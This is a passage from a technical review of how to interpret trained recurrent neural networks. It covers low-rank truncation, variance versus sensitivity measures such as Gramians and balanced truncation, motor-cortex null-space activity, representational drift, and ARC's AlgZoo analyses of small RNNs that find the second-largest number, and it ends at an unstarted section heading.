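Fitting a new network avoids the ordering problem. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic trained low-rank networks to reproduce the activity of full-rank ones. A rank-one network was enough for context-dependent decisions. When the original matrix was instead truncated to its strongest modes, four or five were needed to reproduce the activity equally well, and many more with some other training settings. The rank-one network also made the right decisions through the original readout, although the fitting had not used the output.

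The method finds higher ranks when a task needs them. In a task that required reporting the stimulus from K steps earlier, the rank it identified rose in proportion to K. Fitting such networks to the path integrator at trained speeds and then testing them at half speed would show whether generalisation itself needs a higher rank.

Strength has another problem in ReLU networks. Multiplying all the inputs to a unit by 10 multiplies its activity by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. The behaviour stays exactly the same, but the strengths of the modes do not. Compare

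[[0, 1], [1, 0]] and [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]]

The first matrix passes activity back and forth between two units, and both of its modes have strength 1. The second does the same with the first unit rescaled, but its modes have strengths 10 and 0.1. The weak mode has one ten-thousandth of the strong mode's weight variance, yet deleting it breaks the loop. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this kind of rescaling in a feedforward network to show that many measures of weight strength can take almost any value without changing the network's function. Hawes and Nolan trained with weight decay, which penalises such lopsided weights, so the effect in their networks is probably much smaller than in this example.

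In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on modular arithmetic and examined how training had changed each weight matrix. Keeping the 50 strongest modes of each change preserved about 88% of its squared size but left accuracy at chance. Five directions taken from the course of training restored 93–99% of the original accuracy. Each of these directions changes all the matrices at once, so the change to any one matrix can still have full rank.

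### Could truncation simply damage the network?

Even if the weak modes are necessary, they might not correct errors. Deleting hundreds of modes is a large change, and any change of that size might make a path integrator inaccurate. If the two strongest modes were each 5.2 times as strong as each of the other 510, keeping only the strongest 224 modes would delete about half of the weight variance, and keeping only the strongest two would delete about 90%. The strengths of the other 510 actually fall off, so keeping 224 deletes less than half, but the single-step test at rank two is still a drastic change.

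Truncation also removes part of the random initial weight matrix. Schuessler and colleagues found that trained networks depend on this matrix, but need only a few modes of the change made by training if the initial matrix is kept intact. Hawes and Nolan truncated the sum of the initial matrix and the change. Truncating only the change would show how much of the apparent need for high rank comes from what the network learned.

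The existing controls don't settle the matter. At half speed, the agent takes twice as many steps to reach the zone, so any inaccuracy has twice as long to build up. This could explain why 128 modes fail at that speed, even though the failure looks selective. The cuts between modes show that inputs to the leading modes matter more than inputs to later ones, but the cuts are not equal in size. The squared connections to mode i, including its self-connection, add up to s_i², so a leading mode 5.2 times as strong as the average mode has about 27 times as much squared weight in its inputs.

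Research on language models suggests a fairer comparison, between groups of singular values removed one at a time. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) divided a layer's singular values into ten groups by size, removed each group in turn and found that size did not reflect importance for the task. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that in some transformer matrices, removing the weakest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle. Removing the weakest tenth changes the matrix less, so the size of the change cannot explain the greater harm.

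For the path integrator, one could compare truncation with random changes to W of the same total size. The random changes should push the state along the same output directions as the deleted modes, because otherwise they would also disturb the location estimate directly. If both did equal harm at half speed, the truncation result would be little evidence that the deleted modes correct errors. If truncation did much more harm, the network would have to be using something specific in the deleted weights.

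Reordering the directions by effect would test how many the correction needs. The sampled states should come from half-speed trials as well as ordinary ones, since operative dimensions are reliable only near the states used to find them. If 40 directions chosen this way restored accurate stopping at half speed, the correction could still depend on the weak modes, but it would not require high rank.

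### Dispensable for which inputs?

Krause and colleagues concluded that most of the connectivity in their trained networks plays essentially no role in the task. Accounting for the ordering and the test distribution reconciles this conclusion with Hawes and Nolan's result, which it seems to contradict.

| Network and test | Ordered by weight strength | Ordered another way |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration, trained conditions (100 units) | 88 | 15, by effect on the next state |
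| Path integration, trained speeds (512 units) | at least 224 | 15, by activity variance |
| Path integration, new speeds (512 units) | more than 128 | more than 35, by activity variance |

Neither network works well with only its strongest modes, so Krause and colleagues' result does not show that weak modes are dispensable. A network can lose only the part of W that responds to activity absent from the test, and both strong and weak modes can contribute to this part. Ordering modes by strength mixes it with the part the network needs, which is why the numbers in the first column are much higher.

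The last two rows of the table show the effect of the test distribution. With the same ordering by activity variance, the number rises from 15 to more than 35 when the speeds change. Similarly, Krause and colleagues' motion dimensions perform poorly in the colour context. An experimenter who had tested only motion trials would have called some of the weights for colour dispensable.

The criteria for success also differ. Krause and colleagues allowed a fourfold error in a task where only the sign of the average matters. A path integrator accumulates errors over the whole run and must stop within a zone that covers 5% of the track, so weights that have only a small effect at each step can determine whether it succeeds.

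A network can generalise well to new conditions without using more dimensions if those conditions share the structure it has learned. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a recurrent network learned to predict the behaviour of several dynamical systems. With a bottleneck layer, it also generalised to unseen rotations of those systems and to systems absent from training, and the paper suggests that the bottleneck was necessary for this generalisation. The activity in the bottleneck had only as many dimensions as the systems. It is still unknown whether path integration at new speeds has a similar low-dimensional solution that reinforcement learning failed to find.

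## When large variance is merely tolerated

Activity in a network can vary widely along a direction that the behaviour does not depend on, while a low-variance direction can carry the output. Variance measures only how far inputs move the state along a direction. To recognise a direction that the behaviour does not depend on, we also need to know how much the output changes as a result of that movement.

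### Reach and sensitivity in a linear network

Control theory has a matrix for each of these quantities. Take a linear network

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B u_t

y_t = C h_t

The controllability Gramian adds up the effects of all past inputs on the state:

P = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

If the inputs are independent noise of variance 1 at every step, P is the covariance matrix of the hidden state, and its eigenvectors are the principal components. The observability Gramian adds up the effects of the state on present and future outputs:

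Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ CᵀC A + (Aᵀ)² CᵀC A² + …

If we push the state by a vector v and then leave the network alone, vᵀQv is the total squared change in the output from that moment on, so Q measures sensitivity with the later steps included. Both sums converge only if all activity eventually dies away. For a network with a line attractor, we would have to stop both sums at the end of the trial, and in a long trial Q would mostly reflect the selection vector.

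Now let

A = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

with unit noise entering coordinate 2 and the output taken from coordinate 1. A push of 1 to coordinate 2 produces outputs of 0, 10, 10, 7.5, 5 and so on, and their squares add up to about 296. A push of 1 to coordinate 1 produces 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their squares add up to 1.33.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (diagonal of P) | 296 | 1.33 |
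| Share of the variance | 99.55% | 0.45% |
| Sensitivity (diagonal of Q) | 1.33 | 296 |

Coordinate 2 accounts for 0.45% of the variance, but fixing it at zero silences the output because coordinate 1 has no other input. Ranking coordinates by sensitivity alone would be no better than ranking them by variance, since it puts coordinate 1 last even though the readout uses only that coordinate.

Both rankings also depend on the units. Suppose we measure coordinate 1 in units 100 times as large and adjust the weights to compensate. The output stays the same, but the variance of coordinate 1 falls from 296 to 0.03, so coordinate 2 now accounts for nearly all the variance. The sensitivity of coordinate 1 rises from 1.33 to 13,333.

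The eigenvalues of the product PQ do not depend on the units. Their square roots, the Hankel singular values, are about 28.8 and 11.0 in this example. Balanced truncation, which the engineer Bruce Moore introduced in 1981, changes to coordinates in which P and Q are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. It then drops the coordinates with the smallest values. Relative to the size of the input, the output error is guaranteed to be at most twice the sum of the discarded values (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025, *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*).

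Dropping the smaller value here allows an error of up to 22, which is large for a network that turns a constant input of 1 into an output of 40. The best single balanced coordinate turns that input into 45, which is fairly close, but it responds to a pulse with 7.5 at the step where the original network still outputs 0, so both directions are needed. Keeping only the first principal component is far worse. The constant input then produces an output of 0.15, even though that component retains 99.6% of the variance.

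So the high-variance direction in this network is functional. Adding a third coordinate gives an example of variation that is merely tolerated. This coordinate receives its own noise with variance 400, retains none of it at the next step and connects to nothing. It becomes the first principal component, with 57% of the variance. Its sensitivity and Hankel singular value are both zero, so balanced truncation removes it without error.

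Chahine and colleagues use this ranking to shrink state space models (sequence models built around linear recurrent systems) during training. That is safe only if directions that start out unimportant stay unimportant. No theorem guarantees this, but the order of the values rarely changed in one eight-dimensional system that they followed through 25,000 training steps.

### Gradients in place of Gramians

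*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) applies the same principle to deep networks, keeping a hidden direction only if inputs reach it and the output depends on it. This is difficult in a nonlinear network because the effect of a perturbation depends on the network's state, so no single pair of Gramians describes the whole network.

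Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient*, replace the Gramians with two averages over the states that the system actually visits. If F is the sequence of outputs over the next L steps, as a function of the current state x, the averages are

W_x = average of x xᵀ

W_g = average of ∇F ∇Fᵀ

W_x replaces P, and W_g, which contains the gradients of future outputs, replaces Q. To sample the gradients, Otto and colleagues run the linearised dynamics backwards from a later output, as backpropagation through time does for a recurrent network. This takes about as much computation as running the system forwards. They collect the sampled states as the columns of X and the sampled gradients as the columns of Y, and take the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. If the states have a Gaussian distribution, the future outputs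 can be predicted from the kept coordinates with a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

They test the method on three variables with the output x₁ + x₂ + x₃:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20 x₁x₃ + u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 20 x₂x₃ + u

dx₃/dt = −5x₃ + u

The third variable, x₃, decays fastest and has little variance. But x₁ grows whenever x₃ is above 0.05, so a brief rise in x₃ has a large effect. If all three variables start at 0.5 and u is zero, x₃ eventually multiplies x₁ by e², or about 7. If they start at 1, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. The two-dimensional model that Otto and colleagues built from states and gradients predicted the output about as well as one they had optimised directly on the training trajectories.

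Their larger test was a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables, in which a small disturbance near the nozzle grows as it travels downstream. Forty principal components reconstructed the flow better than forty balanced coordinates at nearly all times. But a model built on the principal components missed the growth of the disturbance, probably because the strongest components describe the flow far downstream. The balanced model captured the early growth but became inaccurate later. A 15-dimensional version with nonlinear coordinates predicted the flow well to the end.

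This method, like the sensitivity correction to operative dimensions, can miss the effect of crossing a boundary between two choices, so its result still needs to be checked with an ablation.

### Activity the readout ignores

A readout that takes two outputs from 200 neurons leaves 198 directions along which activity has no immediate effect on the outputs. Motor cortex seems to use such directions before a movement. Its neurons become active well before the muscles respond much, and synapses cannot change fast enough to disconnect the two. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues found in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014) that the changes in different neurons largely cancel in the readout. For example, if a muscle responds to r₁ + r₂, the two rates can go from (10, 10) to (15, 5) without moving the arm.

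This output-null activity may still be needed, because the state at the end of preparation determines the movement that follows. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, studied a model of motor cortex with 200 neurons that controls the torques at an arm's two joints. They scored each direction in the model's state space by the total squared torque error during the movement that results from a push along that direction just beforehand. In a linear network, the observability Gramian measures this error. Only about eight directions mattered. Pushes along the others either died out almost at once or changed the neurons' later activity in ways that cancelled in the torques. The model therefore tolerates variation along most directions, even though the preparatory activity as a whole is essential.

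Cancellation does not explain every case of preparation without movement. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded from a region that controls smooth eye movements in monkeys. Preparatory activity there predicted the coming movement, which is evidence against a purely output-null account. The paper proposes that the region's output sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. This signal has no effect when nothing on the screen is moving, so a test without a moving target would wrongly classify it as merely tolerated.

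In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter chooses which combinations of neurons move the cursor and so knows the output-null directions exactly. *Constraints on neural redundancy* reports that monkeys' neural activity along these directions was coupled to the activity that moved the cursor, at least over the hundreds of trials after the experimenter changed the mapping. The activity also varied much less than cursor control allowed. These results are evidence against the idea that the brain leaves the null directions alone, letting activity along them vary freely or settle at whatever level uses the least energy.

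### Errors that need no correction

Todorov and Jordan proposed a general reason for harmless variability in 2002, as part of optimal feedback control, a theory of movement. Corrections take effort and add noise, so the best controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. This minimal intervention principle implies that variation will build up where it does no harm.

Suppose two signals have to add up to a fixed total, and at every step noise of variance 1 disturbs both their sum and their difference. A controller halves the error in the sum at each step and ignores the difference. The variance of the sum settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, while the variance of the difference grows by 1 per step and reaches 100 after 100 steps. Principal component analysis would rank the difference first, with about 99% of the variance, because the task does not depend on it.

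Kao and colleagues derived a controller of this kind for movement preparation by minimising the expected movement error plus a penalty on the energy of the control signals. Starting from random deviations, the controller quickly removed errors along the directions that affect the movement, while errors along other directions lingered or grew. Reaches were accurate after 50 milliseconds of preparation, although most neurons had not yet settled. With a constant input instead of feedback, errors shrank at the same rate in all directions, and reaches were still badly distorted after 300 milliseconds. Oblique networks, which learn to suppress noise along their output directions and leave more of it elsewhere, show a similar pattern without an explicit energy penalty.

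### Drift and equally good solutions

Variation can also build up over much longer times. In representational drift, the activity that represents a stimulus changes over days or weeks while performance stays the same. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that stimuli the network has learned to ignore can cause this drift.

The simplest case is a one-layer network y = Wx that learns to represent the m input directions with the most variance and ignore the other n − m. Any rotation of its outputs is an equally good solution. Once the network has learned the task, a new input changes its weights by

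ΔW = η W x_kept x_ignoredᵀ

where η is the learning rate and the two vectors are the parts of the input that the network keeps and ignores. The change is zero if either part is missing, but an ordinary input contains both. The weights therefore keep fluctuating, and over time the fluctuations rotate the representation. If the kept directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones a small variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

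η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the variance of the ignored stimuli makes the drift four times as fast. With m = 30, raising n from 50 to 80 increases the number of ignored dimensions from 20 to 50, so the drift should be 2.5 times as fast.

Random changes in the synapses would also cause drift, but its rate would not depend on the ignored stimuli. Pashakhanloo tested this difference with images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. As m increased, the drift caused by learning sped up and then slowed to zero at m = 20, where no dimensions were left to ignore. With strong synaptic noise, the drift rate kept rising as m increased.

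Pashakhanloo found the effect of ignored stimuli in several simple networks, none of them a recurrent network trained on a task over time. In a two-layer network, the hidden representation rotates and the output weights rotate with it, so the behaviour tolerates this drift only if the readout can adapt. A readout fixed on the first day would gradually fail, so the drift would not count as tolerated variation in a test that keeps the original readout.

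Networks that learn the same task from different starting weights can also reach different solutions, which researchers call solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 tanh networks on flip-flop memory, sine generation, path integration and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. The basic design used 50 networks of 128 units for each task, all trained to the same error. The researchers then compared the networks' dynamics, their recurrent weights (after matching units as closely as possible) and how much their errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as in training.

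| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Training that reshapes the network more | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Harder tasks leave less freedom in the dynamics, as one would expect. They also push the weights further from their random starting values, which may be why the final weights differ more. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence of similar connections. (For network size, Huang and colleagues held the amount of reshaping constant, because larger networks otherwise tend to reshape themselves less.)

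A difference between networks does not show that either network could do without the direction in question, because two networks might store the same memory along different directions, each essential in its own network. Networks that were equally good by training error also made different errors on longer trials, so part of the variation that looks harmless in training affects behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, the weight changes that are harmless on one task may affect behaviour on others.

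Irrelevant activity can also hide a shared solution. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network could keep a familiar solution in one subspace and pad the rest of its state space with activity unrelated to the task. Suppose this padding has 99 times the variance of the solution. The activity of a network with only the solution would then predict just 1% of the variance in the padded network, although the padded network's activity would predict the unpadded network's perfectly. The two networks would appear almost unrelated on several popular similarity measures. Qian and Pehlevan chose their penalty so that networks could not satisfy it by padding.

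### Large signals for simple features

Learning also affects how much variance a useful signal receives, as with the simple and complex features in Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's feedforward network. They found a similar bias towards features learned earlier. Both signals are necessary, but the network can tolerate their difference in size because a larger readout weight can compensate for a smaller signal.

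*Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) showed that this imbalance can produce misleading results in regression and measures of similarity between networks, as well as in principal component analysis. The paper also discusses the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The patterns it processes bear almost no visible relation to the calculation, yet the decrypted answer is correct. The example shows that a system can compute something without giving it a recognisable share of the variance, though nobody has suggested that trained networks encrypt their activity.

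### Why variance might follow importance

There is a serious argument on the other side. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, argue that training itself tends to align variance with sensitivity. For a layer with activity h, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and define

H = average of h hᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, reduces the activity in every direction in proportion to H. Noise from training on a few examples at a time increases the activity in proportion to G. If the weights have settled, the two effects balance and H is proportional to G. A direction that does not affect the loss has no gradient, so nothing replaces the variance that weight decay removes, and the direction disappears from the activity.

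Under this balance, principal component analysis would be a good way to find functional structure. H and G would have the same eigenvectors in the same order, so ranking directions by variance alone would select the same ones as ranking them by variance and sensitivity together. In the fully aligned case, the theory implies that all surviving directions have equal variance. Principal components would then separate the useful directions from the useless ones but could not rank the useful ones.

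Ziyin and colleagues do not expect full alignment in every layer. Learning from small batches keeps the weights fluctuating even at the lowest loss, which disturbs the balance. They often found different relations in different layers of the same network. In one of the partly aligned cases they derive, variance is inversely proportional to G, so the directions with the most variance are the least sensitive.

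It is also unclear how far the argument applies to recurrent networks. It concerns the weights between two layers, but a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, and its activity at one step affects the gradients at many others. The argument also depends on weight decay, which Huang and colleagues did not use, so useless activity could presumably survive much longer in their networks. Their low-rank and sparsity penalties made the solutions more alike, which fits the idea that removing this activity requires some penalty on the weights.

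Large activity may also support a computation without containing the answer, as in Russo's explanation of the large rotations in motor cortex. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* reports that the largest component was almost identical for reaches of different direction, curvature and distance. Such components made up half or more of the variance. They cannot specify which movement to make, but a monkey also has to start moving at the right time, so it would be premature to call them merely tolerated.

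The evidence from cycling with one arm is harder to interpret. According to *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, the dominant signals were nearly identical in the hemisphere that drives the moving arm and the one that does not. Tangling was low in both, as expected if large signals keep a rhythm robust to noise. But nobody knows whether the non-driving hemisphere helps generate the rhythm, so its large signals might be a harmless copy of signals that support the movement in the driving hemisphere.

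### Insensitive differences between brains

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond variance*, compared variance and sensitivity across people, using brain scans of more than 1,000 participants performing working-memory and language tasks. They reduced each scan to 100 regions that are either "up" or "down" at each moment. They then fitted a statistical model with one parameter for each region's excitability and one for the coupling between each pair of regions, for a total of 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 parameters per person. The model's Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a small change in any combination of parameters alters the predicted activity. Its eigenvectors are combinations that can be ranked by sensitivity.

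People's parameters differed most along insensitive directions. The most sensitive directions resembled low-variance principal components of these differences rather than the leading ones. Chen and colleagues best tracked working-memory performance with a combination of about 165 of the 5,050 directions. They added directions in order of sensitivity and stopped when prediction no longer improved, so the procedure favoured sensitive directions to some extent. Still, the combination predicted the performance of participants left out of the fit better than a standard method did.

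Differences in functional connectivity, the correlations between regions' activity, showed the opposite trend and were largest along the sensitive directions. Both trends could partly come from limited data. With N independent samples, the random error in a fitted parameter has a variance of about 1/(Nλ) along a direction with sensitivity λ, so even people with identical brains would seem to differ most along insensitive directions. A change in the parameters changes the model's average activity and correlations by λ times as much, so the same error would produce a variance of λ² × 1/(Nλ) = λ/N in these quantities, which is largest along the sensitive directions.

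The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests: large differences in a model's parameters need not matter for its activity, much as large changes in a network's weights can be harmless. It does not show that most of the variance in brain activity is irrelevant, and its connectivity results suggest otherwise. The link to performance is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter anyone's brain activity.

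### Telling tolerated from supporting variance

If ablating a direction damages behaviour, and the edited states are still normal for the network, the variance along that direction is not merely tolerated. The direction could either contain the answer or only support the computation, and two further interventions can distinguish these cases. One replaces the activity along the direction at every step with activity from another ordinary trial. The other shrinks the direction's own activity towards its average in small increments and measures errors at several noise levels.

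| | Activity from another trial | Weaker activity |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | Output moves towards the other trial's answer | Output changes even without noise |
| Supports the computation | Answer stays the same, though its timing may shift | Errors rise, mainly when there is noise |
| Tolerated | No change | No change at any tested noise level |

The noise levels matter because a supporting signal can seem useless in a test with little noise. In Russo's figure-of-eight example, a third signal of size β separates the two passes through the crossing. Suppose the network uses the sign of that signal to choose its exit. Without noise, β = 1 and β = 0.25 work equally well. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to the signal, the network takes the wrong exit on about one pass in 30,000 when β is 1, and on about one in six when β is 0.25. Shrinking a merely tolerated signal would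 not change the error rate at either noise level.

Like any ablation, this comparison should cover the full task distribution and groups of directions as well as single ones.

Experimenters can rarely clamp one direction of activity in an animal, but they can disturb many neurons at once and watch which deviations the circuit corrects. Minimal intervention predicts that harmful deviations will disappear before the movement, while tolerated ones may remain. However, fast recovery alone does not show that a direction is harmful, since some harmless disturbances in the model of Kao and colleagues also died out almost at once.

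In a more informative simulation, Kao and colleagues disrupted the network for 400 milliseconds during preparation by exciting 60% of its inhibitory neurons, then let it recover. The arm reached accurately afterwards, although the activity still deviated from its usual state. They then repeated the simulation but shuffled the remaining deviations among the neurons just before the movement. This changed the direction of the total deviation but not its size, and the reaches were distorted.

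## Complete explanations of whole networks

A complete explanation of a network would show how its weights produce the output and why the network is right as often as it is. A list of the directions the network needs is not enough, because it does not explain how they work together. Researchers have come close to a complete explanation only for very small recurrent networks. In larger ones, they have found mechanisms that let them predict how the network responds to interventions, but not how often it makes mistakes.

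### Small networks as test cases

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, the correct output is the third position.

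These networks have the simplest form from the first section, with ReLU in place of tanh:

h_t = ReLU(W h_(t−1) + B u_t)

y = C h_n

The hidden state starts at zero, and the network reads one number u_t at each step. After the last of the n numbers, the readout gives one output per position, and the position with the largest output is the answer. A network with 2 units that reads 2 numbers has 2 weights in B, 4 in W and 4 in C, so it has 10 parameters. A network with 4 units that reads 3 numbers has 32 parameters, and one with 16 units that reads 10 numbers has 432.

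### Estimating accuracy from the weights

For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights, without generalising from examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate and judges it in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling, which means running the network on N random lists and taking the fraction it gets right. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error of this fraction is p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3% and 1,000 lists, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the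 matching sampling principle, roughly the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always match sampling.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A check that would succeed by chance half the time counts as one bit, and one that would succeed once in 2,048 times counts as 11. The total includes the checks made in the explanation and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy afterwards. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. This standard is harder to meet than matching sampling, which ARC now concentrates on.

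### The 10-parameter network

A hand-built version shows how the smallest network works. Its weights are

B = (1, −1), W = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], C = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

After the first number, one unit holds u₁ if u₁ is positive, and the other holds −u₁ if u₁ is negative. In both cases W turns this state into (−u₁, u₁). Adding the second number gives (u₂ − u₁, u₁ − u₂), and the ReLU and readout return these same two values as the outputs. If the second number is larger, the first output is larger, which correctly marks the first number as the second largest. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped, so the network is always right.

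The trained network has the same signs, but its weights have different sizes. After rescaling the units so that B is again (1, −1), ARC found

W = [[−a, b], [c, −d]]

with a and d between 0 and 1, and b and c at least 1. A ReLU network is linear for as long as the same units stay active. The plane of possible inputs (u₁, u₂) therefore divides into six wedges, and in each one the second output minus the first has the form

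αu₁ − βu₂

with α and β positive. In four of the wedges, the answer is right whatever the exact sizes of the weights. For example, if u₁ is positive and u₂ is more than c times as large, only the first unit is active, and the difference is proportional to au₁ − u₂. This is always negative, as it should be.

The other two wedges contain the line u₁ = u₂, where the right answer changes. Both units are active there. Suppose the readout gives them weights of −p and q in the difference between the outputs. For positive numbers, the difference is then

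(pa + qc)u₁ − (p + q)u₂

The network switches its answer exactly on the line only if p(1 − a) = q(c − 1), so the amount by which a falls short of 1 has to balance the amount by which c exceeds 1. After training, they balance to within about one part in 2,048 in both wedges.

The error rate follows from this number. If α and β differ by a small fraction ε, the network's boundary makes an angle of ε/2 with the correct line in each of the two wedges. The inputs are Gaussian and equally likely to lie in any direction, so the fraction of wrong answers is

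ε/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating it as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists.

The signs of the weights explain what the network does but do not determine its error rate. With p = q = 1, a = 0.8 and c = 1.2, the weights balance exactly. Raising c to 1.3 makes α 5% larger than β. If both wedges were off by that much, the network would fail on one list in 126, about a hundred times as often, even though no weight would change sign.

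Surprise accounting counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each entry of W is larger than 1, 4 bits for comparing α and β in the four easy wedges, and 11 bits for each of the two near-equalities, for a total of about 40. ARC considers this a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to find the near-equalities too. ARC did not measure that amount, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

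### The 32- and 432-parameter networks

Checking every linear region becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. For the 32-parameter network, which is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The resulting estimate of its accuracy is about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network and used the analysis to handcraft a version that is 99.99% accurate.

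The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that a few of its 16 neurons form a nearly separate circuit. Writing n₂ for the activity of neuron 2 and so on, and u for the new number, the updates are approximately

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(u − n₂ − n₄)

n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − u)

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − u)

The table follows these neurons through the list 1, 5, 2, 4.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
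|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 4 sum to the maximum so far, or to zero if every number so far is negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Neuron 7 holds the current maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest one. In the third row, neuron 7 is at 3 because the maximum is 5 and the latest number is 2, while neuron 6 is at 0 because the maximum without the 5 is 2.

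Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. Neuron 1 uses the other four neurons to leave out the number one step further back. ARC extended the idea by hand to a 22-unit network, which computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn and is 99% accurate.

This shows that the strategy can solve the task, but the trained network has only 16 units and cannot be a copy of the hand-built one. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to units in the hand-built network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and the updates above are only approximate, so ARC has not been able to turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It has set this problem as a public challenge.

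Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on the post. They fitted formulas to the activity of more neurons and worked out which units are active after the largest numbers arrive. Jacob Hilton of ARC asked one of them to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deriving correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Hilton later called the progress "fairly marginal" and said he did not recall any other specific work on these networks in the previous six months.

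### Networks that switch at random

Other researchers have explained how a larger network works without trying to derive its performance. The 150-unit networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, mentioned earlier for their readout directions, have ReLU units and receive only Gaussian noise as input. The hidden Markov models they imitate emit a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current hidden state. The simplest model has two states, each of which emits its own symbol 99% of the time, and a 5% chance of switching states at each step. Because a random process has no single correct output, training compared the distribution of the network's sequences with that of the target model's sequences.

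When the researchers removed the noise, the network's activity always settled at the same fixed point, so the network does not have a separate stable fixed point for each hidden state. Noise drives the state around a closed orbit whose radius grows in proportion to the noise variance. The orbit has two slow regions, one for each symbol.

The researchers divided the orbit according to how long it takes for the most likely symbol to change. This takes more than 8 steps in the slow regions and fewer than 2 during a switch. A "kick-zone" lies between the two. When they restarted the network several times from a state in a slow region, with different noise each time, the paths spread apart. Paths that started from the middle of a switch stayed close together. Noise therefore determines when a switch begins, and the network's own dynamics then complete it almost deterministically.

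Two groups of three "kick neurons" start the switches, one group for each direction. In the slow regions, their input is far below zero, so the ReLU keeps them silent. In the kick-zones, their input is close to zero, so a little noise can activate them. The neurons in each group excite each other and inhibit the opposite group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise. Each population excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

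To test this account, the researchers multiplied the activity of the kick neurons by a chosen factor.

- **Ablation (factor 0).** The state stayed in its current slow region and never switched. Removing the noise that reaches the kick neurons through the larger populations had the same effect.
- **Enhancement (factor 2).** The state overshot the opposite slow region. Amplifying the noise from the larger populations did this too.

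The network kept switching when the researchers manipulated neurons outside these populations. The ablation is also less likely than most to create an abnormal state, because kick neurons are normally silent in the slow regions.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show why the network switches as often as it does. Explaining the rate would require calculating from the weights how quickly noise accumulates and how close the kick neurons are to their threshold. The network may also differ from the target process. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the process has been there, but the paper describes the network's switching as nearly periodic, which would make a switch more likely after a long stay. The paper's measures of symbol frequencies and step-to-step changes would not directly reveal this difference.

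### An agent that plans

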